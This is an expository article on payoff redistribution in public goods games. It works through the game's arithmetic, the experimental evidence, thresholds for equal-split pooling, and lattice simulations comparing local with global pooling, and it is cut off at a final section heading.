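# Payoff redistribution in public goods games, compared with punishment and reward

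## The public goods game and the idea of redistributing payoffs

A public goods game models a situation in which a group does best when all its members contribute to a common project, but each member does better individually by letting the others contribute. Economists run the game as an experiment with real money. Biologists and physicists use it as a mathematical model of how cooperation spreads or dies out. The upkeep of a village water system is a typical real-world case, since everyone drinks the water, including those who never helped pay for the pipes.

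One proposed remedy is payoff redistribution, in which a rule collects part of the players' earnings after the game and pays it out again, either within each group or across a larger population. Nobody has to identify and fine the players who contributed less. The same tax rate can raise or lower contributions, depending on the arrangement.

### The game

In the standard, linear version, each of n players holds some tokens and decides how many of them to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits the result equally among all n players, whatever each of them put in. A player who starts with e tokens and contributes c of them ends up with:

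payoff = e − c + (r/n) × (sum of all contributions)

Players who pay into the pot are contributors. Those who do not, but still take their share of it, are free riders. (Much of the literature calls them cooperators and defectors.)

Each token put in the pot becomes r tokens, and its contributor gets back r/n tokens. Contributing one more token therefore changes the contributor's final payoff by r/n − 1, which is the return on contributing. Experimental papers usually report r/n instead, which is called the "marginal per capita return". When r is between 1 and n, the return on contributing is negative, even though every contribution increases the group's total payoff.

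Take five players with one token each, and let r be 3. A contributed token becomes three, and its owner gets back 0.6 of a token, a loss of 0.4. If all five contribute, the pot grows to 15 and everyone goes home with 3. If nobody contributes, everyone goes home with 1. But if four contribute and one does not, the pot grows to 12 and each share is 2.4, so the free rider, who also kept a token, has 3.4. The same gap appears whatever the others do:

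| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The only one here is that everyone contributes nothing and ends with 1 instead of 3. Players do not need to guess what the others will do, because free riding earns 0.4 more in every row. In theory, playing several rounds does not help if everyone knows when the game ends. A self-interested player free rides in the last round because nothing follows it. That removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first.

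### What people do in experiments

In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) describes a simple design in which four students each receive $5 and put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each student gets back 50 cents for every dollar they contribute. Purely self-interested students would contribute nothing, but Ledyard judged from the evidence that such a group will usually give between $8 and $12 of its $20.

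Contributions fall when people play the game repeatedly. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round, and the average then dropped by 2.4 percentage points per round.

That is an average over many different games, and contributions do not always start near one half. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the value of r/n and whether players could chat. In the games without punishment, players contributed 73% of their endowment on average. Averages can also hide differences between players. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis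 and Fu, 2025) ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, using groups of five, a multiplier of 2 and 12 lempiras per round. The mean contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but after the third round players separated into low and high contributors, and few switched later.

Researchers disagree about why contributions decline. Some think most people are conditional cooperators, who will give if others do but prefer to give slightly less than others. Fischbacher and Gächter, in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2010), trace the decline to this preference. Others think many players misunderstand the game at first and then learn from their earnings that contributing costs them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tried to separate the two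 explanations by controlling what 616 Swiss participants saw between rounds. Some saw only their own earnings, and others saw only what their groupmates had contributed. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among those who saw their earnings, which favours the learning explanation.

Evidence from outside the laboratory complicates both accounts. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Repayment decayed within each loan and rebounded when the next loan began. They attribute the decay to fading motivation and effort rather than learning. Their setting is a different game, though, because a group keeps its access to credit only if it repays in full.

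The dispute matters for redistribution, which works mainly by changing the return on contributing. If people respond to their own earnings, they should respond to that change too, but perhaps slowly. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten experiments in which r was larger than n, so contributing everything was best for both the individual player and the group. Participants started by contributing about 66% of their endowment and adjusted only gradually, which suggests that players may not notice at once when contributing is profitable.

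### Players who imitate

Much of the theory of payoff redistribution does not assume that players calculate which choice is best for them. In the evolutionary version of the game, each player has a strategy, to contribute or to free ride, and occasionally copies someone who earned more. The same mathematics covers biological reproduction. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, give the example of a colony of microbes, some of which release a chemical that benefits every cell nearby. The cells that do not produce it avoid the burden of making it and, other things equal, multiply faster.

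The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, which is very large and in which chance alone decides who plays with whom. Suppose that a fraction x of the population contributes. Any player then meets (n − 1)x contributors on average among the n − 1 others in the group, regardless of the player's own strategy. A contributor earns r[(n − 1)x + 1]/n − 1, and a free rider earns r(n − 1)x/n. (These models usually leave out the endowment, which adds the same amount to everyone's payoff.) The difference between the two is r/n − 1, the return on contributing once again. The replicator equation, the standard description of such a process, is:

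dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of contributors − average payoff of free riders)

The last bracket is negative for every value of x, so the share of contributors falls to zero. Imitation in a well-mixed population therefore has the same outcome as self-interested calculation.

This changes when players have fixed neighbours. Most models of this kind put the players on a square lattice, a grid whose edges wrap around so nobody sits at a border. Each player forms a group of five with their four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on those neighbours. Everyone therefore plays in five overlapping groups and adds up the five payoffs.

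For example, suppose r is still 3 and a straight front divides the grid, with contributors on one side and free riders on the other. A contributor at the front belongs to groups that contain 18 contributions in all, and earns 0.6 × 18 − 5 = 5.8 after contributing to five pots. The free rider across the front belongs to groups with only 7 contributions and earns 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. Contributors do better here because they mostly play with each other. However, a lone free rider in the middle of a block of contributors earns 12, while each neighboring contributor earns 8.8.

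Which effect is stronger depends on r. Perc and colleagues report that contributors on lattices survive only if r/n is above 0.6, so in groups of five the advantage along a straight front is not enough when r is 3. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) argues that the square lattice is sufficient to reveal all relevant outcomes. That seems fair for regular grids, where the exact grid matters little, but it is less safe as a claim about societies. Perc and colleagues also describe networks in which some players have far more neighbours than others. Contributors there can survive at r/n = 0.3 if each spreads one fixed cost over all their groups.

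### The imitation rule and selection strength

These models need a rule for who copies whom. The most common one takes its formula from the Fermi function of statistical physics. Pick a player i and another player j at random (on a lattice, j is a neighbour of i), compare their payoffs, and let i adopt j's strategy with probability:

1 / (1 + exp[β × (payoff of i − payoff of j)])

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) uses the rule in this form. The probability of copying j is one half if the two payoffs are equal. It rises towards 1 as j's payoff moves above the other player's and falls towards 0 as it moves below, so players sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake.

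The selection strength β sets how sharply imitation responds to payoff differences. At the front, the contributor earns 5.8 and the free rider 4.2, so the free rider copies the contributor with probability 0.96 when β is 2, but only 0.58 when β is 0.2. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, note that β covers the whole range from random drift, where payoffs are irrelevant, to strict imitation of whoever earned more. Many lattice papers write 1/κ or 1/K in place of β, so a larger κ means weaker selection. This is easy to get backwards because some of these papers call κ itself the "selection intensity".

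*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) sets out two properties of the formula that follow from its use of payoff differences. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing, and multiplying everyone's payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength by that factor. Sharing payoffs across a whole population both multiplies everyone's payoff by the same factor and adds the same amount to it.

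On a lattice, researchers have to find the outcome by simulation. A simulation usually starts with equal numbers of contributors and free riders placed at random, applies the imitation rule repeatedly, and records the share of contributors once it settles. Perc and colleagues recommend grids of 200 to 1,600 players per side, because on a small grid one strategy can die out by chance. They also warn that updating all players at once can produce spurious results, especially when selection is very strong.

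### Collecting payoffs and paying them out

Payoff redistribution adds a stage after the game. In the earlier example, four contributors had 2.4 tokens each and one free rider had 3.4. If everyone must put half of their payoff into a pool that is then divided equally among the five players, the pool holds 6.5 tokens and each player receives 1.3. The contributors end with 2.5 each and the free rider with 3.0. The group's total is still 13, but the gap between the free rider and the others has halved, which makes free riding somewhat less attractive.

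Four choices define a scheme of this kind: what it collects, from whom, who receives the proceeds, and by which rule.

The simplest scheme collects a fixed fraction of each payoff, the pooled share p, which was one half in the example. Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues (2020), in *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons*, collect this share within each group, and only from what players earn beyond their own contribution. *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (2018) taxes only the part of a payoff above a threshold.

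A threshold also partly determines who pays, because players below it owe nothing. Pei, Wang and Du (2016), in *Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation*, likewise exempt players whose payoff is zero or negative. Other schemes charge players for what they did rather than what they earned. Under the tax-subsidy rule that the economist Josef Falkinger proposed in 1996, players who contributed less than average pay a tax.

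Redistributed payoffs may go to members of the same group or neighbourhood (local pooling) or to the entire population (global pooling). Pei and colleagues compared the two on the same lattice and found that local pooling helped contributors and global pooling hurt them. The 2018 model can also redistribute wealth to a chosen set of beneficiaries, and this choice strongly affects how much cooperation results.

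Finally, schemes differ in how they divide the money. Equal-split pooling gives everyone the same amount, regardless of what they contributed. Falkinger's rule pays those who contributed more than average. Other schemes let the players decide. In *Pure Redistribution and the Provision of Public Goods* (Sausgruber and Tyran, 2006), each member of a three-person group could transfer up to six points between the other two. If no money is lost in the transfer, all of these schemes are budget-balanced, meaning that payments in and out sum to zero.

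Several other interventions look similar to redistribution but work differently. A tax before play changes how much people can give. In *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025), for example, a government taxes incomes before a repeated game of voluntary transfers begins. In a public goods game, such a tax would leave the return on each contributed token at r/n − 1. Some models change r itself, and *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) makes it depend on how many players contribute. A fine takes money from a free rider without giving it to anyone, and under peer punishment the player who imposes it pays as well, so the group's total shrinks. A bonus also costs the giver money, and the recipient may get more or less than the giver spent. In the games that Alsobay and colleagues ran, each coin spent on a reward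 gave the recipient between half a coin and one and a half coins. Redistribution only moves money that the players already have. The categories can overlap, since a tax on everyone's payoff that pays for bonuses to contributors is both a redistribution and a reward.

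## Sharing payoffs equally within the group

When the five players in the earlier example pooled half of their payoffs, the free rider's lead over the contributors shrank from 1 token to 0.5. A smaller lead does not by itself make contributing worthwhile, because that depends on how a player's own final payoff changes when they put one more token into the pot. Equal-split pooling can turn that change from a loss into a gain, and the pooled share at which it does so depends only on the multiplier r and the group size n.

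### When contributing starts to pay

With a pooled share of p, each player ends up with:

final payoff = (1 − p) × own payoff + (p/n) × (sum of the group's payoffs)

Suppose one player contributes an extra token and nobody else changes anything. That player's own payoff changes by r/n − 1, as in the plain game, and the player keeps a fraction 1 − p of the change. The group as a whole gives up one token and gets r tokens back, so the sum of payoffs rises by r − 1, and the player receives p/n of that. The return on contributing becomes:

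(1 − p)(r/n − 1) + (p/n)(r − 1) = r/n − (1 − p) − p/n

The right-hand side compares two uses of a token. In the pot, a token still brings its owner r/n, whatever the pooled share. A token that the player keeps used to be worth 1. Now the rule takes p of it and gives p/n back, so it is worth 1 − p + p/n. Contributing pays if r/n is the larger amount, which means:

r > 1 + (1 − p)(n − 1), or equivalently p > (n − r)/(n − 1)

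Without pooling, p is 0 and the condition is r > n, as in the plain game. With complete pooling, p is 1 and the condition is r > 1. Every member then receives the group's average payoff, so contributing raises a member's own payoff whenever it raises the group's total.

For five players and r = 3, the return on contributing is −0.4 + 0.8p, which is positive when p is above 0.5. The earlier example used p = 0.5, so the free rider ended with 3.0 tokens and would have ended with the same amount by contributing like everyone else. In the envelope game that Ledyard describes, with four students and a doubled pot, the students would have to pool more than two thirds of their payoffs for the return to be positive.

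In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) reach the same threshold from a different question. They ask what fraction of the group's total payoff each player would have to receive, on top of their own payoff, before the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. For the public goods game the answer is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), or 0.2 when n is 5 and r is 3. Because nobody has that extra money to hand out, they also consider a designer who can only divide up what the game produced. In this example, scaling the payoffs down to fit that total leaves each player with half of their own payoff plus a tenth of the group's total, which is equal-split pooling at p = 0.5.

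Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study a similar scheme. Their players sign a contract before the game to keep a fraction of their payoffs and divide the rest among the *other* players, with no share returning to themselves. For the public goods game, their formula gives a maximum kept fraction of r/n, or 0.6 in the five-player example. This agrees with the pooling threshold, because a player who pools half and gets a fifth of that back keeps 0.6. Willis, Du and colleagues also note that repeating a game for a known number of rounds does not reduce how much players must give up. Players need the full incentive in the last round and therefore, by the same backward reasoning as before, in every round.

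The threshold is sharp because the game is linear, meaning each token is worth the same however many others are already in the pot. Other dilemmas respond to pooling more gradually. Apt and Schäfer look at a shared resource, such as a pasture, that yields less per unit the more heavily its users exploit it. They show that no partial sharing of payoffs makes the best total level of use an equilibrium, because close to that level a user who takes slightly more gains noticeably while the group loses very little. Partial sharing still helps, though. In their version of the game with five users, the equilibrium yields 56% of the best possible total payoff without pooling, 75% when users pool half of all payoffs, and 97% when they pool nine tenths.

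### What the pool has to collect

Equal-split pooling works only because it also redistributes the tokens that free riders kept. If the rule taxed only the tokens paid out from the pot, no tax rate would change anyone's payoff, because the pot already pays everyone the same amount. With four contributors and one free rider, for example, the pot pays each of the five players 2.4 tokens. A tax of one half would collect 1.2 from each, or 6 in total, and equal division would return 1.2 to each.

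The free rider also kept one token, so the rule collects another 0.5 tokens from that player and nothing more from anyone else, then gives 0.1 to each of the five players. The free rider's payoff falls from 3.4 to 3.0, and each contributor's rises from 2.4 to 2.5. Although the pool holds 6.5 tokens, the net transfer from the free rider to the other four is only 0.4. Equal-split pooling is therefore a tax on uncontributed tokens with the proceeds shared by all, which makes it equivalent to Falkinger's rule in this game.

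A tax on a different base can have the same effect. Hintze and colleagues, for example, tax the surplus in a model that leaves out the endowment. In the same group, the free rider earns 2.4 and pays tax on all of it, while each contributor deducts the contributed token and pays tax on 1.4. At p = 0.5 the pool holds 4 tokens, and after each player receives 0.8, the free rider has 2.0 and each contributor has 1.5. Adding the endowment of one token gives 3.0 and 2.5, as before. Without the deduction, everyone would pay the same tax on 2.4 and get the same amount back, so payoffs would not change.

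A designer could instead change how the pot is divided. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), the group divides one part of the pot equally and the rest according to performance, as judged by each player's neighbours. In the simulations, cooperation rose as the equally divided part shrank. This rule requires someone to assess each player's conduct, whereas equal-split pooling requires only a record of each player's payoff.

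### Group size

Equal sharing may require an almost complete tax in a large group, even if a lower tax is enough in a small one. With r = 3 and 100 players, the threshold tax rate is 97/99, or about 0.98, because a contributed token returns only 0.03 to its owner and pooling has to reduce the value of a kept token below that.

How the threshold changes with group size depends on what happens to the pot when more people share it:

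| Group size | Contributing pays above this p if r = 3 | Contributing pays above this p if r/n = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The middle column describes a good that is diluted as the group grows, such as a harvest shared among more people. The right-hand column describes a good that serves each user equally well no matter how many there are, such as a flood wall. With this second kind of good, a larger group needs slightly less pooling, though never less than 1 − r/n. Apt and Schäfer find the same contrast between two textbook games. As the number of players increases, the temptation to free ride grows in the public goods game with a fixed multiplier, but shrinks in a many-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives a fixed benefit to every other player.

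Willis and colleagues show that players in larger groups can keep less of their payoff only when each gift is diluted across the group. In one of their games, a player can either take 1 for themselves or give 3 to others. With two players, each can keep up to three quarters of their payoff and still have a reason to give. If the 3 is spread over everyone else, players can keep up to three fifths in a group of three, a quarter in a group of ten and 3% in a group of 100. But if each player's gift goes to one particular neighbour, they can keep three quarters in a group of any size. The neighbour who receives the gift promises a quarter of their own payoff to the giver, and nobody else needs to promise the giver anything.

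Passing the threshold also has little effect in a large diluted group. Even with complete pooling, the return on contributing is (r − 1)/n, or 0.4 tokens in the five-player example and 0.02 tokens in a group of 100. Under the imitation rule with a selection strength of 2, a player comparing two payoffs that differ by 0.02 copies the strategy with the higher payoff with probability 0.51. Contributors would still spread in theory, but so slowly that chance or copying mistakes could easily hide the trend. People who learn from their own earnings might not notice the difference either.

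### Earning less than a free rider and still gaining

If a group pools a share p of its payoffs and p is below 1, a free rider still earns more than a contributor in the same group. Everyone receives the same amount from the pool, so a player who keeps a token earns 1 − p more than one who contributes it, which is the part of the token that is not pooled. This is true even at values of p where a player would earn more by contributing than by keeping the token.

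The next table repeats the five-player game from the previous section with r = 3, but now the players pool 80% of their payoffs:

| Other players who contribute | Final payoff from contributing | Final payoff from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.76 |

Within each row, contributing earns 0.24 more than free riding, so a player who takes the others' behaviour as given should contribute. However, a contributor and a free rider in the same group appear in different rows. In a group with four contributors and one free rider, the free rider has four contributing partners and ends with 2.76, while each contributor has three and ends with 2.56. The free rider is 0.20 ahead of the others but would still gain 0.24 by contributing.

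Whether contributing spreads depends on which of these comparisons players act on. A player who calculates the best reply compares payoffs within a row. Players who copy successful others may instead compare only the members of their own group. They then see free riders doing better than contributors, and free riding spreads at any pooled share below 1.

In a large population that forms new groups at random, imitation favours contributors once p is above the threshold. Contributors and free riders still meet equally many contributors on average, so their average payoffs differ only by the effect of their own choice. With x again as the share of contributors, the replicator equation becomes:

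dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [r/n − (1 − p) − p/n]

The bracket does not depend on x, so whatever mixture the population starts from, the share of contributors rises towards 1 if the pooled share is above the threshold and falls to 0 if it is below.

Contributors can earn more on average, even though free riders earn more within every mixed group, because they tend to be in groups with more contributors. Each contributor's group contains at least one, the contributor itself. If half of the population contributes, contributors are in groups with three contributors on average, and free riders are in groups with two. At p = 0.8, an extra contributor raises every member's final payoff by 0.44. A free rider earns 0.20 more than a contributor in the same group, so contributors earn 0.24 more on average, as in the table.

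In a finite population, contributors do slightly worse than this because they cannot be their own partners. *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* derives the effect for a simpler game, in which each player can pay a cost c to give a partner a benefit B. In a population of N players, contributors earn on average c + B/(N − 1) less than free riders, and the second term vanishes as N grows. The same correction applies to the public goods game. With groups of five and r = 3, contributors need a pooled share above 0.502 to come out ahead in a population of 1,024, and above 0.625 in a population of 20, a common size for a laboratory session. If the population is a single group of five, even complete pooling only brings them level with the free riders.

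### The simulations by Hintze and colleagues

Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, tested the threshold with simulated evolution. This is the published version of their preprint on group-level selection. They changed the name because selection at the level of the group would require whole groups to reproduce, and in their model only individuals do. They work with the share that players keep, 1 − p, and call it the degree of selfishness. For groups of five, the condition r > 1 + (1 − p)(n − 1) then predicts that cooperation begins at:

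r = 4 × selfishness + 1

The simulation reuses a model from *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012). In that paper, 1,024 individuals each play with four randomly assigned partners. Each individual inherits a probability of contributing. After every round, the program replaces 2% of the population with offspring of other members, and members with higher accumulated payoffs are more likely to be parents. An offspring usually copies its parent's probability of contributing, but 2% of the time it receives a random number instead. Hintze and Adami also checked that contributors and free riders met contributors equally often, which makes average payoffs depend only on the player's own choice.

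Hintze, Staudacher and their co-authors ran the version without punishment for values of r from 3 to 6 in steps of 0.2, and for selfishness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each of the 176 combinations, they ran 100 independent populations for 100,000 generations, then traced the ancestry of the survivors and averaged the last 100 generations. With no redistribution, individuals evolved to contribute only when r was above 5. As selfishness fell, they began to contribute at lower values of r, as predicted. The individuals also carried a gene for punishing, which had no effect in these runs. Its average value drifted to 0.5, as expected for a gene that is not under selection.

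The simulations confirm that the threshold still holds with random mutation, a finite population and players who contribute only some of the time. They add little else, because when groups form at random, the average advantage of contributing has the same sign whatever the mix of contributors and free riders, so the direction of evolution was to be expected.

The paper claims that cooperation is "ubiquitously present" once selfishness is below 0.5, even without punishment. This is true in its simulations, but only because of the settings chosen. At a selfishness of 0.5, the predicted threshold is r = 3, the lowest value simulated, so every run with lower selfishness was above its threshold. If r is 2, the same formula requires selfishness below 0.25, so players have to pool more than three quarters of their payoffs. If r is 1.5, they have to pool more than 87.5%. The 0.5 limit is also specific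 to groups of five. With ten players and r = 3, selfishness has to be below 0.22.

Hintze and Staudacher presented the idea to general readers in Dalarna University's *New economic redistribution scheme for wealth could benefit everyone*. They illustrate the scheme with a pooled share of 20%, which they describe as fictional, and say that the share needed to overcome the tragedy of the commons can be "fairly low". In groups of five, a 20% share removes the dilemma only if r is above 4.2. Without pooling, the dilemma disappears at r = 5, so a 20% share resolves only the mildest cases. At r = 3, it reduces the loss on each contributed token from 0.40 to 0.24, so a self-interested player would still free ride.

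Hintze and Staudacher also suggest a basic income that rises and falls with a community's economic success, which the published paper ties to gross domestic product. Group size matters even more here, because in a very large group the amount p/n that comes back from a player's own payment is negligible. Contributing is then profitable only if the share of their payoff that people keep is smaller than r/n. Someone who gets back a thousandth of what they contribute would have to give up more than 99.9% of their payoff. The model therefore offers little support for the idea that a moderate tax, paid out equally across a country, would make contributing individually profitable. They say that much more research is needed before anyone changes an economic system.

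### Relatedness and caring about others

Equal-split pooling gives each player a stake in the others' success. If each of n players pools a fraction p of their payoff, a player's final payoff gives a weight of 1 − p + p/n to their own original payoff and p/n to each other member's. Biologists use a similar weighting to explain why animals help their relatives. Under W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the relatedness between the two (one half for full siblings), exceeds the cost to the helper.

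Under pooling, the weight a player's final payoff gives to another player's earnings, divided by the weight it gives to their own, plays the same role as relatedness. With five players and p = 0.5, these weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the ratio is one sixth. When r is 3, contributing a token costs a player 0.4 before pooling and brings the other four 2.4 in total. One sixth of 2.4 is 0.4, so the player breaks even, as the threshold formula predicts. Five unrelated players would have to pool five sixths of their payoffs for the ratio to reach one half, the relatedness of full siblings.

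A person who cares about the other players would make the same choices without a pool as a self-interested person would make with one. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, model this with players on a square lattice who play two-person games with their neighbours. Each player tries to maximise a mixture of their own payoff, with weight 1 − Q, and the other player's, with weight Q. For two players, pooling a share p of their payoffs corresponds to Q = p/2, so Q = 1/2 corresponds to complete pooling. Szabó and Szolnoki trace the idea to studies of animal behaviour among relatives by Maynard Smith and Grafen.

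With Q = 0, universal defection took over throughout the prisoner's dilemma and in part of the stag hunt, a milder game in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. With Q = 1/3, this happened in a smaller range of games. With Q = 1/2, it did not happen at all, and when players made almost no mistakes, the population settled into whichever arrangement gave the highest total payoff. Values above 1/2, which equal sharing cannot produce, bring back poor outcomes. Players with Q = 1 care only about the other person's payoff and can end up as badly off as selfish players, which Szabó and Szolnoki call the "lovers' dilemma".

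Their players decide whether to switch by checking if it would raise their own weighted payoff, which is the comparison within a row of the table above, rather than by imitating others. *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors* (Wu and Yang, 2014) combines sharing with imitation. Players on a 256-by-256 lattice play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. Each player then divides a fraction of their total payoff equally among those neighbours, and may copy a neighbour who has more after sharing. Wu and Yang interpret the fraction as the degree of relatedness between neighbours.

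Without sharing, cooperators died out unless the benefit of cooperating was at least about 11 times its cost. When players gave away 20% of their payoffs, a benefit of about 6 times the cost was enough, and at 40%, about 3.2 times was enough. When they gave away more than 70%, cooperators took over the whole lattice even if the benefit was only twice the cost. Wu and Yang explain that neighbouring cooperators increase each other's shares, while neighbouring defectors have little to share. Part of this effect comes from the lattice, so the percentages do not carry over to groups that form at random.

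*Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) models a population of selfish players and players who care about their neighbours' payoffs. Cooperation became more common overall as the caring players gave more weight to their neighbours' payoffs.

Caring about others' payoffs can motivate players to contribute just as pooling does, but only pooling redistributes what they earn. With five players and r = 3, as before, a player who gives the others' payoffs the same weight that pooling 80% would give them would choose to contribute. If groups form at random, though, contributors still earn 0.4 tokens less than free riders on average, so if people copy whoever earned more, the caring players gradually disappear. When the group actually pools 80% of its payoffs, contributors earn 0.24 tokens more than free riders on average, and imitation favours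 contributing.

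## Local and global sharing in structured populations

The equal-split pooling discussed so far shares payoffs among people who play together in randomly formed groups. In real life, people tend to have fixed neighbours, and taxes often go into a pool much larger than a neighbourhood. Pei and colleagues simulated players on a lattice and found that local pooling helped contributors while global pooling hurt them. This difference comes from how players imitate each other.

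### Two pools on one lattice

The players occupy a 100-by-100 grid of the kind described earlier, and a contributor puts one token into each of five pots. Players receive no endowment, so only a contributor can end a game with a loss.

Local pooling happens after each game. Each member pays a share p of their income from that game, the five members split the proceeds equally, and a player's final payoff is the sum over all five groups. Global pooling happens only after all five games, when each player pays a share p of their total income into one pool that the whole population splits equally. In both schemes, players whose income is zero or negative pay nothing but still receive their share of the pool. Pei and colleagues liken the local scheme to a transaction tax that flows back to the industry that paid it, and the global scheme to a personal income tax.

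Each player then compares final payoffs with one randomly chosen neighbour and may copy that neighbour, with a probability given by the usual formula with κ = 0.5 (a selection strength of 2). All players update at the same time. The simulations run for 10,000 generations under local pooling and 30,000 under global pooling before measurement begins, and the results are averages over 50 starting positions.

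*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives a benchmark for the same lattice without any pooling. At an intermediate selection strength, contributors survive only if r is above 3.74, and they eliminate free riders only if r is above 5.49. In terms of r/n, these limits are about 0.75 and 1.10. (The limit of 0.6 mentioned earlier is lower, possibly because the limit depends on the selection strength.)

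Local pooling lowered these limits substantially. Cooperation rose steadily with p, and when players pooled everything, contributors took over the whole lattice even at r/n = 0.35 (r = 1.75), less than half the r that contributors need to survive without pooling. Pei and colleagues also followed the population over time at r = 3.5, slightly below that survival limit, and again each increase in p led to more cooperation.

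Global pooling had the opposite effect. As p rose, cooperation declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Pei and colleagues defined the critical tax as the point where the curve bends most, which marks the start of the sharp drop, and found that it increases with r/n. Cooperation could therefore withstand a higher tax when the multiplier was higher, although it also collapsed faster beyond the critical point once r/n was above 0.95. They mapped the critical tax for r/n from about 0.8 to 1.1, which is nearly the same range in which contributors and free riders coexist without pooling, so there is some cooperation that a global tax can destroy.

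### Global pooling as weaker selection

To see why, suppose for the moment that everyone pays the tax, and that a player with a loss gets back a share p of it. Let A be the average payoff in the population before pooling. After pooling, a player who earned π ends up with (1 − p)π + pA. The second part is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when two players compare themselves:

final payoff of i − final payoff of j = (1 − p) × (payoff of i − payoff of j)

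The imitation formula multiplies this difference by the selection strength β. A population with a global tax of p therefore behaves exactly like an untaxed population with a selection strength of (1 − p)β. Whoever earned more before the tax still has more after it, but players imitate the higher earner less reliably.

In these simulations, a 50% global tax lowers the selection strength from 2 to 1, and a 90% tax lowers it to 0.2. In the earlier example of a straight front, a 90% tax would cut the probability that a free rider copies the contributor opposite from 0.96 to 0.58. When p is 1, everyone has the same payoff, so a player copies a neighbour with probability one half. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) describes the same limit without a tax, reached for any value of r as the noise in imitation grows without bound. Pei and colleagues did not simulate a global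 tax of 100%.

Weaker selection hurts contributors on a lattice more than free riders, even though the tax shrinks both groups' payoff leads by the same proportion. Contributors depend more on each other and survive in compact clusters, and a cluster avoids shrinking only if players along its edge usually copy the better-off neighbour. Noisier copying breaks up the edge and leaves more contributors among free riders, where they earn little.

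In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) measured how noise affects the survival of contributors. In groups of five on a square lattice, contributors needed the lowest r/n to survive when imitation was almost free of noise, and the required value rose steadily as noise increased. In groups of two, extreme noise removed the lattice's benefit, and contributors needed r to be above n, as in a well-mixed population.

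This explains the critical tax. Raising p has the same effect as adding noise, which raises the r/n that contributors need. Cooperation collapses when this requirement exceeds the population's actual r/n, so a population with a higher r/n can sustain cooperation up to a higher tax. The same reasoning explains why, at r/n = 0.9, a higher global tax softened the fall in cooperation at the beginning of a simulation but led to less cooperation at the end. At the start, contributors are scattered and free riders do well, so weaker selection slows the free riders' gains. Later, weaker selection also slows the recovery that clusters of contributors would otherwise bring about.

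Weaker selection can also help contributors. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, simulated a similar lattice in which each player's payoff comes only from the group centred on that player. With r = 4.8, cooperation was higher at κ = 0.1 than at 0.01 or 1. A 90% global tax has the same effect as multiplying κ by ten, so in this model it would increase cooperation if κ started at 0.01 and reduce it if κ started at 0.1.

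Guan and colleagues also found that the effect of noise depends on how players update. For r of 5.1 and above, more noise steadily lowered cooperation when all players updated at once. When they updated one after another, cooperation fell and then rose again as noise increased. Pei and colleagues used simultaneous updating, so the harm they found at r/n above 1 may partly depend on that choice.

Pei and colleagues derive the factor 1 − p but interpret it as a loss of motivation, arguing that a heavy tax stops people from "pursuing a better life" and produces more free riders. Nobody in the model works less because of the tax, since income only affects which neighbours players copy. Pei and colleagues also say that the rise of the critical tax with r/n matches the logic of progressive taxation, under which richer people pay higher rates. But r/n is the same for every player in a simulated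 population, so the result compares more and less productive populations and does not show how to tax rich and poor members of the same population.

### Local pooling and the copying of good neighbourhoods

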